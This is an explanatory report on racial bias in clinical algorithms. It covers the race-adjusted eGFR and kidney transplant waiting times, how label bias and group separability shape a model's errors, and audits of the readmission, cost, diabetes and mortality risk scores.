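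In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls below 20. The race adjustment raised Black patients' estimates by 16% to 21%, so their unadjusted estimates had to fall to between 16.5 and 17.2 to reach that threshold. If kidney function declines by 3 points a year, this delays a Black patient by roughly 11 to 14 months compared with a non-Black patient who has the same test results. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race*, followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that they reached the threshold sooner when the estimate left out race.

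Researchers disagree about whether the adjustment made the estimates less accurate. Coots and colleagues argue that the older equations were largely accurate for both Black and non-Black patients, and that simply deleting the race term makes Black patients' kidneys look worse than they are, which could lead to overtreatment. Zelnick and colleagues, however, found that the commonly used estimates were a poor match for directly measured kidney function in their patients.

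The two sides also differ over what the estimate is for. An equation that estimates current filtration accurately may still predict poorly who will need a transplant soon. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as White Americans to develop kidney failure. Khor and colleagues cite a study in which estimates without race reduced the difference between Black and White patients in the risk of kidney failure and death. That is a reason to prefer those estimates for transplant decisions, even if they are less accurate measures of filtration.

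A better measurement can remove much of the conflict. Muscle mass affects creatinine more than it affects a protein called cystatin C (Undark, *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments*, 2026). Coots and colleagues report that an equation that uses cystatin C instead of race is approximately calibrated across groups.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes how, in 2021, a task force of kidney specialists and patients recommended dropping race from the eGFR calculation. The US transplant network required a race-neutral equation from July 2022. From January 2023, Black candidates could also regain waiting time they had lost, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*.

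More than 21,000 candidates received a credit, with a median of 1.7 years. The transplant rate for Black patients rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings after the change, and the rate for other patients did not change significantly. Rohan Khazanchi, who led the study, cautioned that a growing supply of kidneys may explain why other patients were not disadvantaged.

Gaps in patients' records also limited the remedy. Fewer than a third of Black candidates received any credit, which required old laboratory results showing that they would have reached the threshold earlier. Some had no diagnosis until their kidneys failed, and some hospitals may have lacked the staff to search old records. Oza cites research suggesting that the policy mostly helped patients with regular access to care.

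### How far medicine has moved away from race

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) cites a March 2025 count of those that still used race or ethnicity, which included 42 risk calculators, guidance on 15 medications, and several devices and laboratory tests.

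Progress also varies by place and by tool. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, October 2026) describes uneven adoption of even the race-free kidney equation. AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms* reports that twelve health systems around Philadelphia agreed to drop race from four tools. Besides the kidney equation, these were a lung-function test, a calculator for vaginal birth after a caesarean, and guidelines on anaemia in pregnancy, according to Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024). In a similar New York City programme, five of the eight institutions that had chosen to work on lung-function tests were still planning the change in 2024, according to the Digital Medicine Society. The California Health Care Foundation attributes slow change partly to clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers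 sharing responsibility for these tools.

Supporters of removal argue that including race in a model treats a social category as a biological one and can direct care away from patients who already get less care. For example, the original calculator for vaginal birth predicted lower chances of success for Black and Hispanic women than for otherwise similar White women, which may have influenced whether doctors encouraged them to try. Its race-free replacement has similar overall accuracy, but Coots and colleagues note that its developers did not report accuracy by race. Without those figures, it is unclear whether some groups of women now get worse predictions.

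### When a race term corrects a fault and when it adds one

The effect of a race term depends on whether the errors are in the predictor or the outcome data. In the family-history example, group B's histories were incomplete but its outcomes were correct. Suppose instead that every history is recorded, but doctors miss half of group B's cases. The table shows the results for people in group B with no recorded family history.

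| Fault in group B's data | True risk | Score without group | Score with group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of family histories missing | 3.1% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| Half of cases missing | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Adding group membership corrects the score in the first row and makes it worse in the second. It improves the fit to the recorded outcomes in both rows, so better calibration or AUC on those outcomes does not distinguish the two faults. The health-cost label is like the second row, because a cost model with race as an input could use it directly to predict the hospital's lower spending on equally ill Black patients. Leaving race out only partly prevents this, because other features may be proxies for race.

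The colorectal cancer study looks more like the first row. Zink and colleagues identified cases from surveys, cancer registries and death records, so the label depends less on any one source. If doctors had still missed more cancers in Black participants, the model would have underestimated their risk, and correcting the label would probably strengthen the case for giving them a higher score.

A model trained on an accurate label can still make inaccurate predictions if its training patients differ from those it will score. An American Heart Association score predicts death in hospital among patients with heart failure. It gives Black patients a lower risk because fewer of them died in the training data. Coots and colleagues suggest that the Black patients in those data may have had unusually good access to cardiologists. In a hospital that serves many uninsured people, including race in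 the score could lead it to underestimate Black patients' risk and direct intensive care away from them.

Race can also be too crude a basis for correcting a measurement. Pulse oximeters estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, and differences in skin characteristics make their accuracy vary across racial groups. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026) warn in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* that models trained on these readings may pass on the errors and amplify them. Suppose a device reads 4 points too high for half of group B and correctly for the other half. The best single correction for the group is to subtract 2 points from every reading, which leaves half the readings 2 points too high and the other half 2 points too low. A device that worked equally well on all skin would avoid both errors.

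A race term is therefore easiest to justify when the outcome is recorded equally well in every group, the training patients resemble the people the model will score, and nobody can yet measure what race is standing in for. PREVENT, a newer set of heart-disease equations, uses a measure of neighbourhood deprivation instead of race, and its developers report suitable calibration for Black patients. Where no such substitute exists, Khor and colleagues regard including race as a practical short-term measure. It can direct follow-up to the patients most likely to need it, but it does not address why their cancer returns more often.

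## Features that reveal group membership and make label bias worse

Developers often leave race or sex out of a model's inputs so that the model cannot treat groups differently. This rarely works, because other features carry much of the same information, and a model that combines many weakly predictive features can sometimes identify a person's group almost perfectly. That may do little harm if the labels are correct, but if they are biased against one group, these features let the model learn a separate, wrong rule for that group.

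### Measuring how much the inputs reveal

The usual test for whether inputs reveal group membership is to train a second model on them to predict the group instead of the outcome. Its AUC measures how well the inputs separate the groups, and 0.5 means they reveal nothing about the group. When Ceccon and colleagues ran this test after removing the protected attribute, the AUC was 0.93 for gender in US census data on income, but only 0.68 for ethnicity in census data on employment.

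Models can predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists generally consider impossible. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUC of 0.91–0.99 from X-rays, 0.87–0.96 from chest CT scans and 0.81 from mammograms. Age, sex, disease and body build do not explain the result, since together they gave an AUC of only 0.65. Developers cannot remove the information by deleting a single part of the image, because one-ninth of a chest X-ray was usually enough to predict race, and the prediction still beat chance when the researchers shrank the image to 4 × 4 pixels.

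How well a model can identify a patient's demographic group depends on the type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well between hospitals. The race predictions seemed to rely on other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

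A high AUC shows how much a disease model could learn about the group, which may be more than it has learned. To measure what trained disease models had learned, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, froze the models' internal features and used them to predict age, sex and race. Models whose features predicted group membership better tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82. They caution that a model may contain this information without using it.

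*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether models use patient characteristics, with 230,697 chest X-rays and six general-purpose image models. The researchers removed from each model's internal features everything a linear formula could link to a given characteristic, then measured how much worse the remaining features were at detecting ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs.

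| Characteristic | AUC for predicting the characteristic | Fall in AUC for the ten findings after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing race barely changed the gap in AUC between racial groups (0.071 before, 0.070 after). The method removes only linear traces, and a more flexible model could still recover sex (AUC 0.97) and race (AUC 0.91) afterwards. Even so, the results suggest that models can contain a lot of information about race and sex but rely on it very little. How much they rely on it depends partly on the labels.

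### Who bears the cost of wrong labels

Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, explain the link between labels and separability with a weighted average:

learned risk = Σ P(group g | inputs) × recorded risk in group g

The sum runs over the groups, and the first factor is the probability that a person with these inputs belongs to group g.

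Suppose 10% of patients belong to group B, and doctors record every case in group A but miss 40% of cases in group B. Patients whose true risk is 30% then have a recorded risk of 30% in group A and 18% in group B. The inputs may also include a feature that indicates group membership but has no bearing on the disease.

| Clue in the inputs | Average learned risk, A | Average learned risk, B |
|---|---|---|
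| None | 28.8% | 28.8% |
| Partial (10% of A and 80% of B have it) | 29.2% | 25.4% |
| Perfect | 30.0% | 18.0% |

The average over all patients is 28.8% in every row, so a better clue to group membership does not change the total underestimate but shifts more of it onto group B. Without a clue, both groups share one rule, and group A's correct labels offset most of the underestimate for group B.

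That repair works only because group B is small. If group B made up 90% of patients, the model would learn a risk of 19.2% for everyone, and errors in group B's labels would harm group A. An audit would find no gap between the groups, although the model would underestimate everyone's risk. Jones and colleagues therefore warn that comparing groups may fail to detect label bias when separability is low.

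### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Jones and colleagues tested this reasoning on five public collections of skin photographs, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. The experiments, which *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* also reports, covered 11 combinations of a dataset and a characteristic. Separability ranged from 0.642 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.986 for sex in chest X-rays. For each combination, they changed 25% of one group's positive labels to negative. They trained ten models on the altered labels and ten on the originals, then tested all of them against original labels.

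The five combinations with separability below 0.9 showed no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, while the other group was mostly unaffected.

Separability may explain less of this pattern than it seems, because all six combinations above 0.9 came from chest X-ray data, where positive labels were far more common. Changing a quarter of the positive labels corrupted 16–24% of the affected group's labels in the X-ray data, but only 3–8% in the other datasets. A model that reproduced every error would lose more accuracy on the X-rays for that reason alone.

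The researchers also used the trained models' internal features to predict the group. When the labels were biased, models retained more group information if the images contained more of it. With the original labels, the amount of group information in the images was not significantly associated with the amount the models retained. This fits with the small effect of race and sex that Kim and colleagues found, since training rewards a model for using group membership when it helps predict errors in the labels.

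In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of different datasets by keeping the images and the task the same. Radiologists grade breast density from A to D, and the model classified about 192,000 mammograms as non-dense (A or B) or dense (C or D). The researchers changed the label to non-dense for 30% of the grade C patients in one group at a time.

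In some groups, all the images came from one scanner manufacturer, which a second model could identify perfectly. For comparison, the researchers split the images at random into three equal groups, which no model could tell apart. They set the threshold so that 10% of non-dense images in a validation set would trigger false alarms. In one version the validation labels were correct, and in the other they had the same errors as the training labels.

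The table shows the true-positive rate for the mislabelled group, measured against correct labels. This is the share of that group's dense images that the model identified as dense, or 100% minus the false negative rate.

| Mislabelled group | Share of images | No label errors | Wrong training labels, threshold set on correct labels | Wrong training labels, threshold set on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
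| Random third | 33% | 91.6% | 91.0% | 82.6% |
| Fujifilm | 2.7% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 72.8% |
| GE | 8.3% | 91.4% | 78.0% | 72.6% |
| Hologic | 89.0% | 91.5% | 89.8% | 51.8% |

With a correctly set threshold, wrong labels hardly changed the rate for the random group but lowered the rates for the small scanner groups by 13 to 17 points. When only Fujifilm's labels were wrong, the rates for the other two manufacturers fell by less than one point. The weighted average predicts this pattern.

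If the validation labels are also wrong, some dense images that the model correctly flags are counted as false alarms, so the threshold has to rise to bring the apparent false positive rate back to 10%. In the Hologic row, the true false positive rate fell to 1.2%, and the model missed almost half of the dense images. Correct validation labels mostly solved this problem for Hologic, but not for Fujifilm or GE, because the majority's scores largely determine a shared threshold.

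Scanner brands are an extreme case of separability, and Stanley and colleagues call for further work on whether the results hold for groups of people. They also assumed that the radiologists' original grades were correct.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, showed that biased labels can make groups more separable inside a model. Segmentation models outline a region of an image, such as a tumour. In one experiment with 30,000 photographs of faces, the researchers shrank the training outlines for a varying share of the women and left the men's unchanged. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, a measure of the distance between men's and women's internal features increased from 0.10 to 0.29. The photographs stayed the same, so the increase came from the labels.

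The researchers measured accuracy by overlap, which is the area shared by two outlines divided by the total area they cover.

| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured against original outlines | Gap measured against altered outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5 points | 11.4 points |
| 75% | 17.0 points | 10.0 points |

An auditor who had only the altered outlines would conclude that the gap had narrowed slightly, when it had tripled. The jump probably occurs because the model includes a pixel only if it is more likely than not to belong inside the outline. Wrong outlines therefore cause most of their harm once they are in the majority.

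Suppressing group information did not reliably help. When half of the women's outlines were shrunk, three methods that make the groups' internal features more alike produced gaps of 5.5 to 6.7 points, compared with 5.5 for ordinary training. On a set of skin images, the same methods reduced the gap from 19.6 points to 13.0–13.9, but also lowered average overlap by 1.4 to 2.0 points.

### When an extra feature makes predictions of the target worse

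Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding a feature can do harm when the label is a proxy, even if nobody is comparing groups. The feature may help predict the label by predicting how it was recorded. Developers can therefore do harm by including every available feature, as they often do on the theory that a useful one improves the model and a useless one does no harm.

Suppose that in each of two areas, half the residents have a 60% chance of committing a crime in any year and the other half have a 20% chance. Police arrest 80% of offenders in one area and 40% in the other. The table shows what happens in the following year.

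| Last year's record | Area | Will offend | Will be arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | Heavily policed | 35% | 28% |
| No arrest | Lightly policed | 38% | 15% |
| Arrest | Heavily policed | 50% | 40% |
| Arrest | Lightly policed | 50% | 20% |

A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and area gives a score of 28% to a person with a clean record in the heavily policed area and 20% to a person with a past arrest in the lightly policed area, but the second person is more likely to offend. A model that uses only past arrests would rank the two correctly. Among people with a clean record, those in the heavily policed area are slightly less likely to offend, because a frequent offender there would probably have been arrested.

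The general result concerns squared error. Let Y be the target of interest, X the existing features and D the amount by which an extra feature Z changes the prediction of the label. Then

change in squared error on the target = E[D²] − 2 × E[Cov(D, Y | X)]

The first term is never negative. The covariance measures whether D moves in the same direction as the target among people with the same X. Adding the feature therefore helps only if D follows the target closely enough.

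Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, if Z enters the prediction linearly, adding it does harm whenever its average relationships with the label and the target, among people with the same X, run in opposite directions. Adding Z also does harm if Z has no relationship with the target. The formula implies that adding Z can be harmful even when it is related to both in the same direction, if a one-unit increase in Z predicts less than half as much change in the target as in the label. If the label differs from the target only by independent random noise, adding features generally helps.

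This condition is hard to check because developers can measure how a feature relates to the label but usually not how it relates to the target. The researchers trained models on 25,918 felony arrests in a US county, but they had to simulate who would later offend. Leaving out the area improved predictions of crime when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests. Including it gave better predictions when they assumed that those people were sufficiently more likely to offend.

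The health-cost data did include a measure closer to the target, which let the researchers confirm that dropping 22 of the 150 predictors (past costs and demographic details) helped in that case.

### Missing records compared with wrong labels

Ceccon and colleagues compared three faults across seven datasets, using eight combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's training records. Separately, they changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative. They also weakened the proxy features by deleting them one at a time, starting with the one most closely correlated with the protected attribute. They left the test sets' records and labels unchanged and repeated each experiment ten times.

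The table shows how many percentage points lower the disadvantaged group's true-positive rate was than the other group's. The image results come from neural networks and the others from logistic regression, a simple statistical model.

| Prediction and attribute | Group separability (AUC) | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
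| Chest disease on X-ray, gender | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| High income (Adult), marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Low-crime community, ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| High income (Adult), gender | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Skin tumour, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Good credit, age | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| No reoffence (COMPAS), race | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
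| Employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Removing all of the group's records caused a statistically significant increase in the gap in only two cases, chest X-rays and income by gender. For income, removing 80% of women's records barely changed the gap (9 points), so most of the increase came from removing the remaining 20%. Flipping a fifth of women's positive labels in that task did as much damage as removing all of their records.

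Wrong labels widened the gap most where the features made group membership easy to predict. In the X-ray data, flipping all of women's positive labels to negative reduced their true-positive rate from 44% to 3%, while men's rose from 46% to 52%. Deleting proxy features weakened the effect of wrong labels on the gender gap in the income data, but made less difference in the employment data, where the proxies were already weak.

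The COMPAS result looks harmless only because the table compares groups, and the gap between them hardly changed. When the researchers flipped all of Black defendants' positive labels, the share of non-reoffenders the model classified correctly fell from 68% to 7% among Black defendants and from 85% to 22% among white defendants. Both groups suffered because the inputs only weakly revealed race.

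Leaving a group out of the training data can be better for it than including it with bad labels. When 20% of the group's positive labels were flipped, removing the group narrowed the gap in six of the eight cases. A model trained without the group applies the rule it learned from the other group's correct labels. If the group is included and the inputs reveal who belongs to it, the model learns from the group's wrong labels instead.

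The evidence for this is weaker than six cases would suggest, because in most of them the improvement was within the variation between repeated runs. The clearest exception was income by marital status, where removing the group's records narrowed the gap from 43 to 29 points. But removal also narrowed that gap by 7 points with the original labels, so label errors do not explain the whole benefit. For chest X-rays, removing women's records narrowed the gap from 9 points to 6, but only because the model found less disease in men. Women's true-positive rate was 39% without their records and 40% when their records were included with a fifth of the positive labels wrong.

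### Is under-representation overemphasised?

Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasise under-representation and that label bias matters more. Their results support this for the datasets they used, but several aspects of their study design made that conclusion more likely.

All the label errors in these experiments changed positives to negatives, so they directly lowered the true-positive rate that the main results measure. Flipping every positive label is also far more extreme than most real label bias. The 20% experiments are more realistic, and in them the gap increased significantly in only four of the eight cases.

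The researchers treated the original labels as correct, although software had extracted the X-ray labels from radiologists' reports and the COMPAS labels depend on the justice system detecting new offences. If those labels were already biased, the "clean" test sets would contain the same errors.

The groups may also have needed similar rules. When the researchers removed everyone who was not white from the employment data, the true-positive rate for those people fell only from 79% to 78%. As in the cut-off example, a group's share of the records matters little when one rule suits everyone. These datasets cannot show what happens when a disease presents differently in two groups.

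Results from both medical datasets suggest that missing records do some harm. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, is more informative than the true-positive rate alone. On that measure, women and people with very dark skin each started one point ahead of their comparison group. Women fell two points behind, and people with very dark skin fell three points behind, after the researchers removed their records. Both changes were statistically significant.

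The conclusion is most likely to apply to a medical model when the inputs relate to the disease in the same way in both groups and each group has enough records to estimate any differences. The labels must also depend on something unequal, such as access to a doctor, and the inputs must reveal group membership. Then, adding more patients with the same faulty labels could strengthen the wrong rule.

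It is unlikely to carry over to a heart-attack model if women's symptoms differ from men's and the training data include few women. It is also unlikely to apply to a skin-cancer model that has few images of dark skin but reliable biopsy results for every patient. In both cases, the main problem is missing records, so collecting more should help.

Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. When high-quality records from a disadvantaged group are scarce, they recommend giving model testing priority over training in the use of those records.

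## What audits of other healthcare risk models found

The 2019 audit compared the care-management score with patients' illness as well as with cost, the label it was trained to predict. Few later audits could do the same, because it requires a measure of illness separate from the label. Most later audits compare a model's predictions with the same kind of hospital visit or diagnosis that the model predicts, and the gaps they find between groups vary in direction.

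### Models that predict hospital use

UC Davis Health, in California, uses a model to find patients whom its care managers might help. The label is an unplanned hospital stay or emergency department visit in the next 12 months, because the health system wanted to reduce both. Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, compared the predictions with a year of records for 114,311 patients. Care managers consider anyone with a score of at least 60%. The table shows the results for hospital stays; the flagged share can be calculated from the other three columns.

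| Group | Had a hospital stay | Flagged | Share of those with a stay whom the model flagged | Share of those flagged who had a stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.4% | 8.6% | 39.2% | 20.1% |
| Black | 8.9% | 13.5% | 51.1% | 33.5% |
| Hispanic | 4.9% | 6.8% | 35.1% | 25.2% |
| Asian American or Pacific Islander | 3.6% | 5.3% | 30.0% | 20.5% |

Although the false negative rate was lowest for Black patients, the model flagged them only 1.6 times as often as White patients, and they went into hospital twice as often. Hispanic patients fared worse, since they had slightly more hospital stays than White patients but the model flagged fewer of them. Calibration tests also suggest that the model underestimated risk for both groups relative to White patients, because Black and Hispanic patients had more stays than White patients with the same score.

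The scores were far too high for everyone because the developers trained the model on equal numbers of patients with and without an event, while only about 7% of the population had one. Balancing the data multiplies the odds in every prediction by about 13 (93/7), so a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a score of about 60%. This inflation doesn't change how the model ranks patients. It also explains why Gupta and colleagues can describe the model as slightly better calibrated for Black and Hispanic patients and also as underpredicting for them compared with White patients. Scores for Black and Hispanic patients are still too high, but by a smaller amount.

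The model also gave relatively low scores to people in the least healthy neighbourhoods. Gupta and colleagues suggest that it lacks information on social conditions and complex needs, but they did not test this. They also could not test the label, because every comparison used hospital visits as the true outcome.

Readmission scores, which hospitals use to decide who gets extra support after discharge, raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) evaluates three of them on 1.9 million discharges in Maryland and 8.7 million in Florida from 2016 to 2019. The label was an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Two of the models, LACE and HOSPITAL, are short point scores, and the researchers had to run HOSPITAL without two of its laboratory results. The third, from the federal agency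 that runs Medicare (CMS), has more than 100 variables. The researchers tested the CMS model on general medical patients, first with its published coefficients and then after retraining it on half of the data.

| Score and state | False negative rate, White | False negative rate, Black | False positive rate, White | False positive rate, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACE, Maryland | 72% | 63% | 11% | 16% |
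| LACE, Florida | 71% | 60% | 12% | 18% |
| HOSPITAL, Maryland | 75% | 69% | 10% | 12% |
| HOSPITAL, Florida | 71% | 59% | 12% | 14% |
| CMS as published, Maryland | 34% | 24% | 43% | 54% |
| CMS as published, Florida | 47% | 28% | 34% | 47% |
| CMS retrained, Maryland | 31% | 26% | 31% | 35% |
| CMS retrained, Florida | 41% | 28% | 30% | 38% |

In every row, the model missed more of the White patients who came back and raised more false alarms about Black patients. Low-income patients differed from everyone else in the same way that Black patients differed from White patients.

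Despite these gaps, a high score was about as reliable for Black patients as for White patients. In Maryland, 11.1% of White and 12.8% of Black patients were readmitted. Combined with LACE's error rates, this implies that about 24% of flagged White patients and 25% of flagged Black patients were readmitted, compared with 9% and 10% of those not flagged. LACE flagged a larger share of Black patients (18.6%, against 12.9% of White patients), so it caught more of their readmissions but also produced more false alarms.

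Wang and colleagues think the label may be biased. They cite research in which White and better-off patients tend to overuse healthcare and Black and poorer patients tend to underuse it. Some White patients who returned to hospital may therefore have been less ill than the label implies, and some Black patients counted as false positives may have needed hospital care but not sought it. Black patients in Maryland had longer hospital stays and more chronic illness, so cutting their support because of a high false positive rate would take help from a sicker group. This explanation is plausible, but the study had no separate measure of who needed to return to hospital.

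The gaps also varied between hospitals and tended to be smaller where more of the patients were Black. A smaller gap did not always mean better outcomes, as readmission rates were above average for both races in Maryland hospitals where over 70% of patients were Black. Retraining the CMS model helped more clearly. In Maryland, it cut the gap in false positive rates from 11 points to 4 and raised the AUC from 0.66 to 0.74.

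*Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (Patel, Baum and Basu, 2024) used data on 10 million Medicaid patients from 26 states and Washington DC to predict emergency visits and hospital stays that good primary care might have prevented. A standard cost-based model identified a smaller share of at-risk Black patients than of at-risk White patients. The best new model, which added trends in each patient's use of care and measures of social conditions, reversed that gap. It also raised the share of all at-risk patients identified from 3.4% to 11.3%, but still missed almost nine in ten. The two models differed in inputs and method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the label. Some of the researchers work for Waymark, a Medicaid care company with an interest in better targeting.

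Models that predict which emergency patients need help with problems such as housing or food can have a similar fault. *Comparing the performance of screening surveys versus predictive models* found disparities mainly in sensitivity, so the models would overlook people in some racial and ethnic groups who needed help. Models that used patients' own answers to screening questions had the same problem.

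### A cost model with no measured gap

The actuarial firm Milliman sells a family of models called MARA that predict health spending. After the 2019 audit, it tested two of them for the same racial bias. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, reported no sign of it. Milliman had a commercial interest in that result, but the report gives enough detail to check the reasoning.

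The test used Medicare claims from 2016 to score patients and claims from 2017 to count their chronic conditions. Black patients were on average six years younger than White patients, so the analysts drew a White sample with matching ages, which gave 135,247 people in each group. In the top 3% of scores from the machine-learning version, White patients had an average of 21.7 conditions and Black patients had 21.5. The difference stayed below 5% in all 10,000 random resamples. The 2019 audit had found a gap of 26.3% at its referral threshold.

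Rode and Leida credit MARA's design, which leaves out past costs, makes little use of procedure codes, and considers whether a diagnosis came from an emergency department or a routine appointment. Leaving out past costs fits the later finding by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues that doing so reduces the harm from a cost label.

Another possible reason, based on Milliman's own figures, is that the same label can be badly biased at one hospital and nearly neutral in a national insurance scheme for older and disabled people. In the matched sample, Black patients cost $978 a month in 2017 and White patients $915, with almost the same number of recorded conditions (9.4 and 9.3). Spending per condition was therefore about $104 for Black patients and $98 for White patients, the reverse of the pattern in the 2019 audit.

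However, this test can miss illness that doctors didn't record, because the analysts counted conditions from diagnosis codes in insurance claims, which also supply the model's inputs. If doctors had coded every condition in White patients but only 80% of those in Black patients, the 21.5 recorded conditions would represent about 27 real ones, and the true gap would be 24%. Rode and Leida acknowledge that undiagnosed illness could be a source of bias. They had no clinical measurements like the blood pressure and blood sugar readings that confirmed the gap in 2019.

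### Scores for diabetes and death

Three diabetes risk scores appear to favour White people for early prevention. *Assessing racial bias in type 2 diabetes risk prediction algorithms* (Cronjé, Katsiferis and colleagues, 2023) applied them to 8,674 White and 1,313 Black adults without a diabetes diagnosis, drawn from US health surveys between 1999 and 2010. It then compared the average prediction for each race with the number of new cases that national surveillance reported over the next eight or nine years. A ratio above 1 in the table means the score overestimated risk. The Framingham figures are for the 1999–2000 survey only.

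| Score | Predicted ÷ reported, White | Predicted ÷ reported, Black |
|---|---|---|
| Framingham Offspring | 7%/5% = 1.4 | 6%/8% = 0.75 |
| ARIC | 2.31 | 1.22 |
| Prediabetes Risk Test | 9.51 | 5.05 |

The last row is not a fair test of calibration. The Prediabetes Risk Test screens for existing prediabetes or diabetes. It flagged about half the population, and nobody would expect all of them to develop diabetes within eight years.

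In each row of the table, the White ratio is about 1.9 times the Black one, although the scores use different inputs and ARIC includes race. This constant factor suggests a common cause, which could be the over-representation of White people in research on diabetes prediction that Cronjé and colleagues point out. The comparison itself may also contribute, because Black participants were about five years younger than White participants while the surveillance rates were adjusted for age, which would make the Black sample's predictions look too low. The study compared predictions with national averages rather than following the same people, so its results can't separate these explanations.

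According to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms*, an analysis that was unpublished in 2023 suggested that the veterans' CAN score identified too few Black veterans at high risk of dying within a year. Age is the most influential input in the model, and Black veterans die younger on average than White veterans, so the model may score younger Black veterans too low. Death is a much less ambiguous label than cost or admission, so the problem is probably that one formula does not suit both groups.

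### A review of 58 studies

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality commissioned a broader search. Tipton, Leas and Flores (2023), in *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities*, screened 11,500 citations and kept 58 studies. Most of these tested ways to reduce a known disparity, and only 17 measured an algorithm's effect on disparities. Eleven of the 17 found that the algorithm perpetuated or widened disparities, five found that it narrowed them, and one found no effect.

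These counts do not show how common the problem is. Researchers may choose models they already suspect, and the 2019 audit is one of the eleven. The largest category also includes both algorithms that widen a gap and algorithms that maintain an existing one. Tipton and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate in 12 of the 17 studies and high in the other five.

A program that searched clinical notes for signs of opioid misuse missed 32% of affected Black patients and 17% of affected White patients. Two studies of an emergency department triage scale found that staff gave less urgent ratings to patients from minority groups, but those patients may have arrived with less serious problems. Most of the algorithms that left a disparity in place did not use race as an input.

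### Why the gaps point in different directions

How people seek care is part of the explanation. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 people in each of three groups have a flare-up of a chronic illness next year. People in group A can usually see their own doctor. Those in group B mostly rely on the emergency department, and many in group C get no care.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
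| Flare-ups | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| See their own doctor | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Go to the emergency department | 80 | 140 | 60 |
| Go without care | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| Average score from a model that predicts emergency visits | 8% | 14% | 6% |

The model predicts its label perfectly, yet compared with group A, it overstates group B's illness and understates group C's. Groups B and C have equally poor access to a doctor, so the direction of the error can't be predicted from a group's disadvantage alone. If the programme's only aim is to reduce emergency visits, group B's high scores are correct.

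Different labels can misstate the same group's needs in opposite directions. In the 2019 audit, total cost understated Black patients' needs, but a label that counted only emergency visits might have overstated them, because Black patients had higher emergency spending than equally ill White patients.

Whether a model appears to disadvantage a group also depends on the measure used. At UC Davis, the false negative rate seems to favour Black patients, but calibration shows that their scores are too low compared with White patients' scores. The harm also depends on how a score is used. Tipton and colleagues describe three studies of severity scores that overestimated deaths among Black patients compared with White patients. In a care-management programme, scores that are too high would bring extra help. But officials had proposed using these severity scores to ration intensive care in an emergency,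 giving priority to patients likely to survive, so a Black patient whose risk of death was overestimated could be denied a ventilator.

All of these audits used US patients. Where insurance and income have less influence on who sees a doctor, the same label could produce a smaller gap or a reversed one.

### The industry after 2019

The score in the 2019 audit came from Optum, a services company within UnitedHealth Group. Morse reports in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* that Optum welcomed the finding that its model predicted cost well but called the researchers' conclusions "misleading". Optum argued that hospitals should use many pieces of information besides cost to choose patients, and that the doctor's knowledge of the patient mattered most. The audit gives that defence little support, because medical review at the hospital it studied corrected little, if any, of the bias.

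The Biden administration later issued rules meant to make health AI more transparent. Tradeoffs discussed them with a federal official and an executive of the records company Oracle Health. Transparency can help a hospital find out what a score predicts, but the hospital still has to decide whether that is the outcome it needs to predict.

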